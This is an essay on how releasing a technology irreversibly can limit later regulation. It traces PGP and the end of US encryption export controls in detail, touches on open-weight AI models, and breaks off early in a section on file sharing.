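# Irreversible deployment as a strategy for constraining future technology regulation

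## How releasing a technology can limit what law can later do

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an e-mail encryption program, because a US Senate bill had persuaded him that Congress might soon make private communication much harder. "We knew we had to change the facts on the ground," he recalled in Brookings' *How Joe Biden Accidentally Helped Us All E-Mail in Private*.

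Irreversible deployment means releasing a technology so that neither its maker nor a government can later withdraw it from those who have it. Anyone who posts a program for strangers to download is doing this, and most such releases have no political purpose. A preemptive release is an irreversible deployment timed or designed to come before an expected restriction. People publish early for many reasons, so calling a release preemptive requires evidence of intent. That evidence is unusually good for PGP. In *Author's preface to the book*, which introduces a printed edition of the program's source code, Zimmermann (1995) described a race to release PGP before such software became illegal. He wrote that he gave it away to "preempt the possibility that the Government could suppress this technology later."

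A similar pattern recurs with file-sharing programs, the Tor anonymity network, encrypted messaging, cryptocurrencies, ride-hailing and printable guns. The newest case is open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. An early release can limit what a later government can do in two different ways, and arguments about the strategy often fail to distinguish them.

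### Copies and constituencies

One limit is physical, because the maker of a technology cannot get copies back once strangers hold them. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers posted a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required safety test. Several people had already downloaded it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, and the model soon spread across the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a general property of open weights and adds that flaws in open-weight models are harder to fix. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish an update and hope that people install it. The problem is harder still for any single government because copies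 cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

Releasing a technology can also limit later law politically, because once it is widely used, the users, firms and investors who would lose from a restriction can resist it. Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, studied companies such as Uber and Airbnb for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Their summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2017) describes firms that ask forgiveness instead of permission and try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators can act. Firms also enlist their customers to lobby for them. The fantasy-sports sites DraftKings and FanDuel paid millions to settle investigations while mobilising their users to help secure laws that let the sites operate.

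A technology can be irreversible without having political protection, and it can have that protection without being irreversible. A ride-hailing company can switch off its app in a city overnight, and a court can order it to, so it is hard to call ride-hailing an irreversible deployment. Its protection comes from the riders and drivers who would complain. Nobody can recall an encryption program with two hundred users, but no legislator would lose a vote by banning it.

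### The arithmetic of recall

Suppose *n* people each hold a copy of a file, and an authority removes each copy with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that it removes all of them is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Copies | Chance that at least one survives | Expected number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | about 10% | 0.1 |
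| 100 | about 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10 |

The chance that at least one copy survives passes one half at 69 copies. Better enforcement is of limited help, because the authority would have to miss no more than about one copy in 100,000 to have a 99% chance of removing all of a thousand copies.

When a work is easy to copy, a single surviving copy can be enough to restore the supply. Biddle, England and colleagues made this argument about songs and films in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002). They assumed that some users will always get a widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that users will copy it if doing so is possible and interesting, and that fast connections link them. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002) summarized the consequence for copy protection as "break once, infringe anywhere". A developer who wants a program to spread has an even easier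 task, because nobody has to break copy protection first.

This calculation assumes that the copies are independent. If all thousand copies sit on one company's server, a single order removes them, and the right value of *n* is 1. Biddle and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, gave real examples. Universities, employers and internet providers hosted many of the early websites offering music files, and those sites dropped out of the mainstream soon after copyright holders sent threatening letters. Even on Gnutella, a file-sharing network with no central server, a tiny fraction of the machines supplied most of the content because most users downloaded without sharing, so a network with thousands of nominal sources may have depended on only a few. The calculation can also underestimate the chance that a copy survives, because it counts copies at one moment, and people who hear that a purge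 is coming can make new copies faster than anyone deletes the old ones.

People also have to be able to find a surviving copy. Biddle and colleagues wrote that any copying network needs a search mechanism, along with ways to add, move, store and play files. They observed that legal action had mostly targeted search.

### Gatekeepers

A restriction can greatly reduce a technology's use even if copies survive. If 90% of users reach the technology through three companies, ordering those companies to block access affects 90% of its use. If a quarter of the blocked users then find another route, the remaining use is the original 10% plus a quarter of 90%, or 32.5%. The restriction has removed about two-thirds of the use, although the chance that a copy survives may still be 99.996%.

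Both figures can be true of the same technology, and which one matters depends on the harm. Lost royalties and unpaid taxes grow with the number of users, so cutting that number by two-thirds gives a regulator much of what it wanted. But if a single determined user could do grave damage, the third who remain matter most. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face take down an AI model, they significantly hinder many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody has rehosted or kept.

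The three companies in the example are gatekeepers: intermediaries, such as exchanges, app stores, internet providers or hosting sites, through which many users pass and which law can order to act. The legal theory comes from Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, who was thinking mostly of accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the theory to the internet and set out Kraakman's four conditions for imposing it:

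- practicable penalties on the wrongdoers themselves cannot deter serious misconduct;
- intermediaries lack sufficient private reasons to prevent it;
- they can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them;
- legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties. Irreversible deployment mainly weakens the condition about alternatives, because users can bypass a gatekeeper through any independent copy. In the example above, the availability of alternatives determines whether a quarter of blocked users find another route or nearly all of them do.

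The detection condition also matters. Kraakman distinguishes bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who have an ongoing relationship with a client and watch what the client does. A hosting site that deletes a named file is acting as a bouncer, which costs it little. Asking it to judge what each customer does with a general-purpose program makes it a chaperone, which costs far more and leads to many more mistakes that harm innocent users.

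Zittrain argued that American law had been able to regulate the internet lightly because of gatekeepers, and that peer-to-peer software was removing them. He thought the Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against Grokster, a file-sharing company, had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software. He expected regulators to turn next to developers and ask them for software that someone can recall or alter after users have it. Such a demand for reversibility would have to reach developers before they released anything.

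Spreading copies of a technology and building a constituency of users can conflict as strategies. Attracting large numbers of ordinary users requires convenience, which usually comes from a company with an office and a bank account, and a court can act against that company. A tool that avoids every gatekeeper may be very hard to suppress, but it may also have too few users to influence politicians.

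### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard explanation for why governments act late comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the book's best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes this difficulty to the constituencies that have "accreted" around a technology. Pollman and Barry give a similar explanation, but in the article's account these constituencies can form without anyone planning them.

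A preemptive release deliberately exploits the dilemma. The developer makes the technology hard to control before anyone can show that control is needed, which removes an option a later government might have wanted. PGP is an imperfect example because US officials believed they already knew the harm, which was that police and intelligence agencies would lose access to messages. Zimmermann thought that keeping them out was the point, so more evidence about the effects of encryption would not have settled the argument.

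Software also fits awkwardly with Collingridge's account of what makes a technology hard to control. He used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that his warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and that his cases included nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. A small free program has none of these features. The control cost is close to zero for a single user, who can delete the program, but it can be enormous for a government because so many people hold copies independently.

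Collingridge advised against decisions that can't be made incrementally. AI developers can partly follow this advice through staged release, giving a model to progressively larger groups and watching for problems. Publishing the weights, however, is a single step, and although developers can test extensively beforehand, they can withdraw very little afterward.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the experience of recent decades refutes the strongest version of the dilemma. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, but the rules did catch up. Civil aviation and nuclear power involved risks that experts understood poorly, yet control still worked fairly well, partly because a small number of competent organisations ran the dangerous equipment. The article counts catching up late as success only if nothing collapses or becomes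 irreversible in the meantime.

A new rule for cars gradually spreads through the fleet, because cars wear out and their replacements come from manufacturers that a regulator can reach. An irreversible deployment removes this route when the technology is a file that can be copied, since copies don't wear out. According to the article, attempts to control technologies with many uses tend to shift from the technology to the behaviour of its users, where enforcement is more scattered and more likely to conflict with civil liberties. The article suggests studying the history of firearms as an example.

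### Four outcomes and a causal test

"The government could not stop it" can describe several different results. Four terms keep them apart.

| Outcome | What happens to the restriction | What happens to the use |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreclosure | Legislators or officials drop it, or never adopt it, because the technology has already spread | It continues lawfully |
| Practical foreclosure | It stands in law | Most of the forbidden use continues anyway |
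| Containment | It stands, and authorities usually apply it through gatekeepers | The technology survives, but law governs most of its use |
| Reversal | It stands and takes effect | Most of a use that was already widespread disappears |

One technology can fall under more than one heading. A government may stop trying to prevent people from possessing a program but still regulate nearly every business built on it. The outcome can also change over the years, particularly when users gradually move to a few companies with convenient services.

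A release counts as legal foreclosure only if a restriction failed because of it, which is hard to prove. The test is whether the restriction would have failed without the release. Zimmermann's story shows how easy it is to overlook this test. The measure that alarmed him was a non-binding resolution that failed shortly after PGP came out. Zimmermann credited the outcry from civil liberties groups, while Brookings reports only that Biden eventually rescinded the measure. Neither account includes PGP among the causes. PGP was plainly a preemptive release, but it may have made no difference to the proposal that prompted it. Its effect on the later fight over export controls is a separate question.

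Timing helps in applying the test, because if a restriction was already losing support before the release, the release was not the only cause of its defeat. It also helps to compare countries where the same technology spread but the law developed differently. Court rulings and industry lobbying are the usual rival explanations. It also matters whether someone else would have released something similar within months. Debates about open-weight models use a similar idea, marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over successive releases. Similarly, a series of releases can decide the outcome even if no single release was necessary.

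The famous cases are also a bad sample because most of them are survivors. If a history covers only tools still in use, every release in it will have succeeded, whatever the true rate. Such a history will omit the early music sites and may omit the original Napster, a file-sharing service with a central index that courts could act on. Biddle and colleagues noted that as court orders shrank the index, the number of users also fell. Evidence about developers' intent is biased in the same way, since journalists seek out developers whose programs lasted and rarely those whose programs vanished. But later developers learned from the failures. Biddle and colleagues credited the weakness of centralised networks with spurring much of the innovation in peer-to-peer design, so a success rate taken from the early cases might understate how well later releases resist the law.

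## Encryption from 1976 to 2000: PGP and the end of US export controls

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people who had never met to exchange secret messages. Before that, sender and recipient needed copies of the same key, and somebody had to carry it between them by a route no eavesdropper could reach. Governments could afford couriers, and the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a 1996 court filing, describes them going to embassies with satchels handcuffed to their wrists. Ordinary people had no couriers, so cheap computers alone would not have given them usable encryption.

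Diffie and Hellman's solution, public-key cryptography, gives each person two linked keys. Alice publishes one and keeps the other private. Bob scrambles his message with Alice's public key, and only her private key can unscramble it. They don't have to share a secret beforehand. Alice can also use her private key to sign a document digitally, and anyone can check the signature with her public key.

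Three mathematicians at MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, turned the idea into a working system called RSA in 1977. A toy version fits in a few lines:

- Alice picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11. She publishes their product, 33, and the exponent 3.
- She works out a private exponent from the primes. Since (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, she needs a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when she multiplies it by 3 and divides by 20. She finds 7.
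- Bob wants to send the number 4. He computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
- Alice computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.

An eavesdropper who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can also find the private exponent. Real systems use primes so large that nobody knows how to factor their product in a reasonable time. Brookings mentions one such product, published in 1977, that nobody factored until 1994.

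RSA is slow, so PGP used it to send a short key for a conventional cipher, which encrypted the message. Most of the political fight was about how long the conventional cipher's key could be.

### Research got out, products did not

The US government first tried to control the research. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes an attempt to make cryptography "born classified", the treatment the Department of Energy claimed for atomic secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal restraints on research and publication. The committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for its opinion. Diffie was a leading opponent of the controls, so this is a participant's account, but the basic result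 isn't in doubt. By the early 1980s anyone could read how public-key encryption worked, and no later government could make that knowledge secret again.

The State Department classed nearly all encryption products as munitions, so exporters needed an individual licence naming the product and the customer. Approval took weeks or months, and officials could refuse even if the customer could easily buy an equivalent product elsewhere.

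No law restricted the use of encryption inside the United States, and Diffie and Landau say the government never seriously asked Congress for one. It had little need to, because export law often weakened the encryption sold to Americans too. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Security features work badly if engineers add them at the end, and a company that sold a stronger version at home would be admitting to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption to everybody.

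In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, which sold software based on the RSA patent, agreed on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a well-designed 56-bit cipher takes 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) times as much work to search as a 40-bit one. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. The last column below shows how long longer keys would take on a machine that breaks a 40-bit key in exactly one month.

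| Key length | Possible keys | Work compared with 40 bits | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 | 1 month |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 65,536 | about 5,500 years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 16.8 million | about 1.4 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | about 2.6 × 10²⁵ years |

A 56-bit key was less secure than the figure suggests, because an agency could buy 65,536 of these machines and break the key in a month. No plausible budget would buy enough machines to break a 128-bit key in that time. The federal Data Encryption Standard (DES), adopted in 1977, used a 56-bit key. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, IBM had originally built a cipher with a 128-bit key and reportedly shortened the key after discussions with the NSA.

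Even encryption limited to 40 bits made eavesdropping harder. Interception equipment must select the messages worth recording within a fraction of a second, which it can't do if they are encrypted, however weakly. Diffie and Landau think that 40-bit encryption on even a few percent of the world's traffic would have been a serious obstacle to intelligence gathering.

### Senate Bill 266 and the release of PGP

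One sentence in Senate Bill 266, which Joe Biden introduced in January 1991, alarmed Zimmermann. It expressed the "sense of Congress" that communications companies and equipment makers should ensure that their systems "permit the government to obtain the plain text contents" of messages when the law authorised it. Zimmermann's *Why I Wrote PGP* calls this a "non-binding resolution" and describes what would have followed if it "had become real law".

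Others were less careful about the distinction. *Practical Privacy Protection, Unless Congress Prohibits It* (Warren, 1991), a computer-magazine column dated nine days before PGP came out, told readers that every US encryption system would have a hole in it if the sentence passed. It also reported that the same language had already reappeared in a second bill, S. 618. So the fear that Congress would keep trying was reasonable, even though this text soon died.

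The bill sped up work on PGP that was already under way. O'Reilly's *PGP and Crypto History* dates Zimmermann's first plans to 1984, when he was a peace activist who wanted to protect political groups at home and human rights workers abroad. He wrote the program's arithmetic routines in 1986. In the first half of 1991, he worked on PGP so intensively that he missed five mortgage payments.

Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recounts how the copies spread. On 5 June 1991 he sent the program to two friends, Allan Hoeltje and Kelly Goen. Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider for political activists with users worldwide. Goen posted it to a Usenet discussion group that distributed source code and to many dial-up bulletin boards around the country. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only", but the label was only advisory and did almost nothing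 to control where Usenet's computers sent it. Zimmermann had expected to leave the program alone for a while and return to paid work, but volunteers from several countries began rewriting it with him. In September 1992 they released a much stronger version 2.0 in about ten languages.

Customs agents called Zimmermann in February 1993 about PGP's spread abroad, but he was still handing out copies in person the next month. In his memoir *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann*, the journalist Garfinkel recalls Zimmermann stopping him in a hallway to say he had something for him in his hotel room.

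Zimmermann has given conflicting accounts of whom he meant PGP to reach. In *Dubois' correspondence*, his lawyer, Dubois, told a magazine in 1995 that Zimmermann intended it for US citizens. In his 1996 declaration, Zimmermann wrote that he wanted the American public to have cryptography, and that he gave PGP away "to inoculate the body politic". But *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (Zimmermann, 2021) says he wanted it to spread all over the world and could not say so during the investigation, because that would have helped a prosecutor prove intent. Yet in 2001, long after the case ended, he still maintained that he had believed the "US only" tag would work. Perhaps he hoped for foreign users but preferred that somebody else export it. He has consistently said that he wanted to release PGP before a ban, which is what makes the release preemptive.

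The first attempts to suppress PGP came from business. Zimmermann had used the patented RSA method without a licence, and Jim Bidzos, president of RSA Data Security, called him a thief. According to WIRED's *Pretty Good Privacy Gets Pretty Legal* (1994), Bidzos pressed CompuServe and America Online to delete the program and demanded that universities remove it from their computers. These were the right gatekeepers to target, but the effort failed because copies had already spread across the internet. Zimmermann agreed to stop distributing PGP in the United States in exchange for the company's promise not to sue. New versions then appeared on servers in Europe and Australia, where the patent had no force, and copies made their way back into the United States.

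The patent holder, RSA Data Security, had more success against infringing copies of PGP with a free toolkit than with threats, though it had not planned this. It released the toolkit in March 1994 for anyone to use in non-commercial programs, and MIT's staff noticed that they could build a legal version of PGP on it. Bidzos insisted on a change that would prevent the older, infringing copies from reading the new version's messages from September 1994. Nobody recalled the old copies, but American users now had a legal alternative and a practical reason to switch to it.

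### The cypherpunks

By then a loose group of programmers and hardware engineers who called themselves cypherpunks had turned this tactic into a doctrine. Timothy May, a retired Intel physicist, had written the *Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in 1988. He predicted that encryption would let people communicate and trade without learning each other's names, undermining governments' power to tax and regulate. He expected states to resist, citing national security and the technology's use by drug dealers and tax evaders. May granted that many of these concerns would be valid but thought the technology would spread anyway.

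Eric Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993) was more practical. Hughes argued that privacy needed software, so cypherpunks would write it and give it away, without much caring whether anyone approved. He wrote that nobody can destroy software or shut down a widely dispersed system, one of the period's plainest statements of irreversible deployment. He worried about companies as well as the state. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who sued the government over its export rules, quotes on his cr.yp.to blog a passage in which Hughes expects no help with privacy from "governments, corporations, or other large, faceless organizations".

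The doctrine better explains how a deployed technology survives than how it comes to be widely used. Hughes conceded that privacy would extend only as far as other people were willing to cooperate. Zimmermann put more weight on the number of users, reasoning that a government would find it harder to criminalize strong cryptography once it became popular. His argument relied on users forming a political constituency, so it could succeed only if millions of people used strong cryptography.

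### Clipper, and a law that did pass

In April 1993 the Clinton White House proposed Clipper, a government-designed microchip to encrypt the public's telephone calls. As *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) explains, the chip used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, which was much stronger than DES. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government kept a copy of each chip's unique key, half at the Commerce Department's standards institute and half at the Treasury. With every call the chip also sent a Law Enforcement Access Field, a block of data that let officials look up the right key. To listen to a call, police needed both agencies to release their halves.

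Clipper was voluntary, but the government planned to buy so many Clipper devices that the market would follow. This was the strategy of irreversible deployment again, this time by the state. Zimmermann recognised it, telling WIRED that "it doesn't matter what the laws are" if the country wakes up one morning with 100 million Clipper phones.

The Clipper chip had little support outside the government. Of the 320 comments that the standards institute received, two were favourable. Apple, IBM, AT&T and other large companies objected through their trade association, and a petition collected more than 50,000 signatures. Although the cypherpunks emphasised writing code, they planned a boycott of AT&T, which had agreed to put Clipper in its phones. In a March 1994 poll, 80% of Americans opposed the chip. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own laboratories, ended the original chip's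 prospects by showing that a user could get around the access field by brute force and hold a conversation that police could not unscramble even with the keys.

PGP had a small part in this. Kehl and colleagues report that Senator Patrick Leahy doubted Clipper would be effective when alternatives like PGP existed, because a sophisticated criminal would be unlikely to choose the one code to which the government held the keys. This was a good argument, but Leahy was pointing to the many commercial alternatives, and the companies that objected were mainly worried about cost, customers and a single approved supplier.

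The FBI had more success with the telephone network. In 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which required telephone companies to build wiretap access into their digital systems. Diffie and Landau call it a major victory for the government. But privacy groups won an exception under which a carrier must decrypt a customer's messages only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. The law therefore applied to phone companies, which were few and easy to find, but not to people who used programs like PGP over their lines.

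Zimmermann objected to CALEA, writing that infrastructure can last for generations while laws and policies can change overnight, so a worse government may end up using a wiretapping network that a decent one built. The same argument could apply to his own work.

### A book, a disk and a lawsuit

The Customs investigation lasted three years. A federal grand jury in San Jose heard evidence, and in November 1994 agents detained Zimmermann at Dulles airport and questioned him without his lawyer.

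Meanwhile, Zimmermann and MIT Press found that the export rules were unclear about printed source code. In January 1995 the press asked the State Department to confirm that a printed book containing PGP's entire source code was outside the export controls. Scanners could easily read the book's typeface, so a foreign buyer could turn the $55 book back into a working program. The department did not answer. The press wrote again, saying that it would publish if it heard nothing within ten days, and the book came out in March. Zimmermann had heard that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA could not agree on what to say.

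In January 1996 the government closed the case without charging him and gave no reason. Diffie and Landau suspect the book influenced the decision, since prosecuting someone for posting what any bookshop could legally sell abroad would have looked absurd. Their explanation is plausible, but it is an inference.

Phil Karn, an engineer, had already tested the distinction between printed and electronic code. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code printed in the back, and a floppy disk containing the same code. The department allowed the book but treated the disk as a munition. Karn sued and lost in 1996.

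Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, got further. He wanted to publish his encryption algorithm, Snuffle. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a form of censorship that the First Amendment almost never allows. The trial court agreed, as did a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in May 1999. The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel, and the court withdrew the opinion, but the government then changed its rules, so the rehearing never happened. Diffie and Landau write that officials were delighted, because they had feared that the Supreme Court would strike down the controls on source code altogether.

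*Bernstein v. United States* set no binding precedent, though people often credit it with one. The Congressional Research Service found that other federal courts had split, mostly according to whether the judges saw code as expression or as a working device. The question was still unsettled when developers later argued that the weights of AI models, like code, are speech.

### The rules change

After Clipper failed, the administration continued to promote key escrow under the name "key recovery". It let private companies hold the keys and offered looser export rules to firms that took part.

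In 1996 an independent study by the National Research Council, requested by Congress, undercut the administration's position on encryption. Many opponents of the controls had expected the study to side with the administration, because former officials dominated the sixteen-member panel and thirteen members had security clearances. The panel recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States. It noted that people had many ways around a ban on unescrowed encryption, and it judged widespread use of encryption to be inevitable in the long run. It also said that DES products should be easy to export, though it wanted Washington to relax export controls gradually rather than abolish them.

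The administration conceded ground in stages.

| Date | What exporters could do |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Ship two approved ciphers with 40-bit keys after a quick review |
| Late 1996 | Ship 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery |
| September 1998 | Ship 56-bit products without that promise |
| January 2000 | Ship retail products with keys of any length after one review |
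| July 2000 | Ship to 23 friendly countries, government customers included, generally without the 30-day wait |

The United States campaigned for key recovery abroad, but in 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to endorse it, and the European Commission rejected it as bad for privacy and probably useless. US negotiators had more success in December 1998, when the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, agreed to control exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. Each country could still apply the agreement in its own way.

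In Congress, Representative Bob Goodlatte first introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act in 1996. It would have lifted most export limits and forbidden mandatory key escrow. The bill eventually had 258 sponsors in the House, a clear majority, but overriding a veto would have taken 290 votes if every member voted. In 1999 it passed all five committees that had jurisdiction, but two of them, Armed Services and Intelligence, rewrote it to be much more restrictive. Its passage by the full House was therefore less certain than the number of sponsors suggests.

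The floor vote was never held. On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would drop key length as the main test, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Diffie and Landau call this a capitulation, though a shrewd one, because the executive branch can later change rules it writes itself. The rules were especially lenient toward open-source programs, whose developers needed only to notify the government before posting encryption code on the web.

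According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the Commerce Department kept some controls. It still reviewed products before sale, required reports after export, and required licenses for strong encryption going to foreign governments and armies. Seven countries that the US government accused of sponsoring terrorism remained off limits. Products for large communications networks, the main target of American eavesdropping, also stayed outside the less restricted "retail" category.

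### Did PGP win?

Zimmermann has given himself varying amounts of credit. In the 1999 update to his essay, he wrote that PGP, along with years of public outcry and industry pressure, "must have worked". In 2021 he said that PGP had started the whole decade of conflict and led every Western democracy to drop its restrictions.

Diffie and Landau spread the credit much more widely. They put internet commerce first, because it created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore. But Bernstein's figures show that online shopping didn't need strong encryption to grow. Amazon's revenue rose from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, and in those years 95% of encrypted web connections were limited to weak 512-bit RSA. (An attacker can factor an RSA key instead of trying every possible key, so a 512-bit RSA key offers far less protection than a 128-bit key in a conventional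 cipher.) Online shopping did create companies that wanted to sell strong encryption and were losing customers for lack of it.

The clearest case was Brokat, a German firm that started in 1994. It took half of the European internet-banking market by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, according to a government advisory panel quoted in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999).

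PGP falls under open-source software on Diffie and Landau's list of causes. Export law was written for finished products from manufacturers whom officials could identify and punish. It was poorly suited to programs written by scattered volunteers, and if an American operating system was exported without its encryption, foreign programmers could put it back. PGP was the first famous example of this problem. Zimmermann also reports that Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the NSA, told him in 2004 that the agency had worried most about the published source code, because it would teach other people to write such programs. This account relies on Zimmermann's memory of the conversation, but it is consistent with the difficulty of controlling open-source software.

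The remaining causes owed little to PGP:

- **The courts.** The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein four months before the announcement, and the new rules spared the government a possible defeat at the Supreme Court.
- **European policy.** Reports about ECHELON, an American-led interception network, persuaded many Europeans that the United States was spying on their companies. The European Union's own decontrol came in June 2000, so it can explain the American changes of that July but not the reversal of the previous September.
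- **Military purchasing.** The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and the controls kept good security out of it.
- **Electoral politics.** Gore was running for president and needed Silicon Valley, which hated the controls.

Diffie and Landau add that the NSA's support for the administration's encryption policy faded. The administration had defended the policy in public by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, and its proposals shifted towards what police wanted, which was access to one suspect's messages under a court order. That was of little use to the NSA, which searched foreign communications in bulk.

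The supply of foreign encryption is the best evidence of how much of this would have happened without PGP. Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States in May 1999, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain made the most, followed by Germany and Canada. The researchers found that the foreign products were, on average, comparable in quality to American ones.

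The count calls for caution because Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the study, and two of the five authors worked for an American security company. Part of the increase came from finding products that the earlier survey had missed, including five from a single Mexican firm. Only 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, definitely used ciphers stronger than DES. Still, 167 strong products were enough to defeat a policy that aimed to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands entirely. One of the ciphers they used was IDEA, a Swiss design with a 128-bit key, which was also the main cipher in PGP 2. Supporters in Congress drew the same conclusion. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the PROTECT Act, a rival to SAFE, the bill was described as letting American firms export strong products as soon as foreign ones matched them.

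PGP also had an American substitute, Privacy Enhanced Mail, an e-mail encryption standard backed by several big companies. Zimmermann learned of it a week before he released PGP. He expected it to crush PGP and briefly considered not releasing his program. But the standard used 56-bit DES and adoption was slow, so without PGP the public would probably have had weaker e-mail encryption and had it later.

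The release of PGP made the export ban unenforceable against PGP itself. By the end of 1992, people all over Europe were using the program even though the law still forbade sending it abroad. This was a narrow form of practical foreclosure. The wider relaxation of export controls in 1999 was partly legal foreclosure, because officials gave up a restriction that foreign products had made pointless. But most of those products came from companies that had never needed Zimmermann's help, and the political support for the change came from an industry that wanted to export. PGP probably brought the end of the controls forward, perhaps by a few years, but they would probably have ended without it.

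This outcome survived the attacks of September 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption after the attacks, but neither the White House nor any colleague joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. Governments returned to it once encrypted messaging became widely used.

### What the controls achieved

US export controls had worked well, though the story of PGP's success leaves this out. Diffie and Landau, themselves critics of the controls, judge that the controls prevented the widespread use of cryptography for forty of their fifty years. Writing in 2000, they called the fraction of the world's communications that was protected "minuscule". They attributed this partly to political opposition and partly to good security being expensive to build and hard to sell. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, the Global Internet Liberty Campaign's survey of national policies,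 still ranked export controls as the most powerful obstacle to encryption eight years after PGP's release.

For most of the 1990s, US export controls contained the spread of strong encryption through mass-market software. Anyone determined enough could get PGP, but almost everyone else used whatever encryption came with their browser. Zimmermann wrote in 2001 that PGP was still almost the only way people encrypted e-mail. He meant it as a boast, but few people encrypted e-mail at all, and Brookings noted more than a decade later that most people's messages were still unencrypted.

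The weak encryption was also hard to remove. To satisfy the export rules, companies had built browsers and servers that could fall back to short keys, and many never took that option out after the government stopped requiring it in 2000. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which an intruder forces a vulnerable browser to accept a 512-bit RSA key, breaks the key within hours and reads passwords sent to a website. A similar attack, Logjam, followed in May. Kehl and colleagues trace both attacks to the decision to split software into domestic and export grades.

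## File sharing from Napster in 1999 to the Cox ruling in 2026

American industry helped to end the export controls on encryption, but in the fight over file sharing, record companies and film studios supported the restriction. They had money, lawyers, lobbyists and a copyright law that already forbade most of what users were doing. Users relied on free programs that became steadily harder to shut down. These programs were irreversible deployments, but they were not preemptive releases in Zimmermann's sense because the restriction was already in force, though some of their developers did try to stay ahead of the next court ruling.

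The college student Shawn Fanning released Napster in June 1999. It let people copy songs from one another's computers. *When Code Isn't Law* (Wu, 2003) reports that Napster claimed sixty million registered users at its height, and that analysts thought they traded nearly three billion songs in one month.

| Design | How users found files | Whom courts could reach | Main legal response |
|---|---|---|---|
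| Napster, 1999 | They searched the company's index | The company | Napster ruling, 2001 |
| Gnutella, 2000 | Each machine passed searches to its neighbours | Makers of popular programs | LimeWire ruling, 2010 |
| Kazaa and Grokster, 2001 | Fast machines kept indexes for slower ones | Companies distributing the software | Grokster ruling, 2005 |
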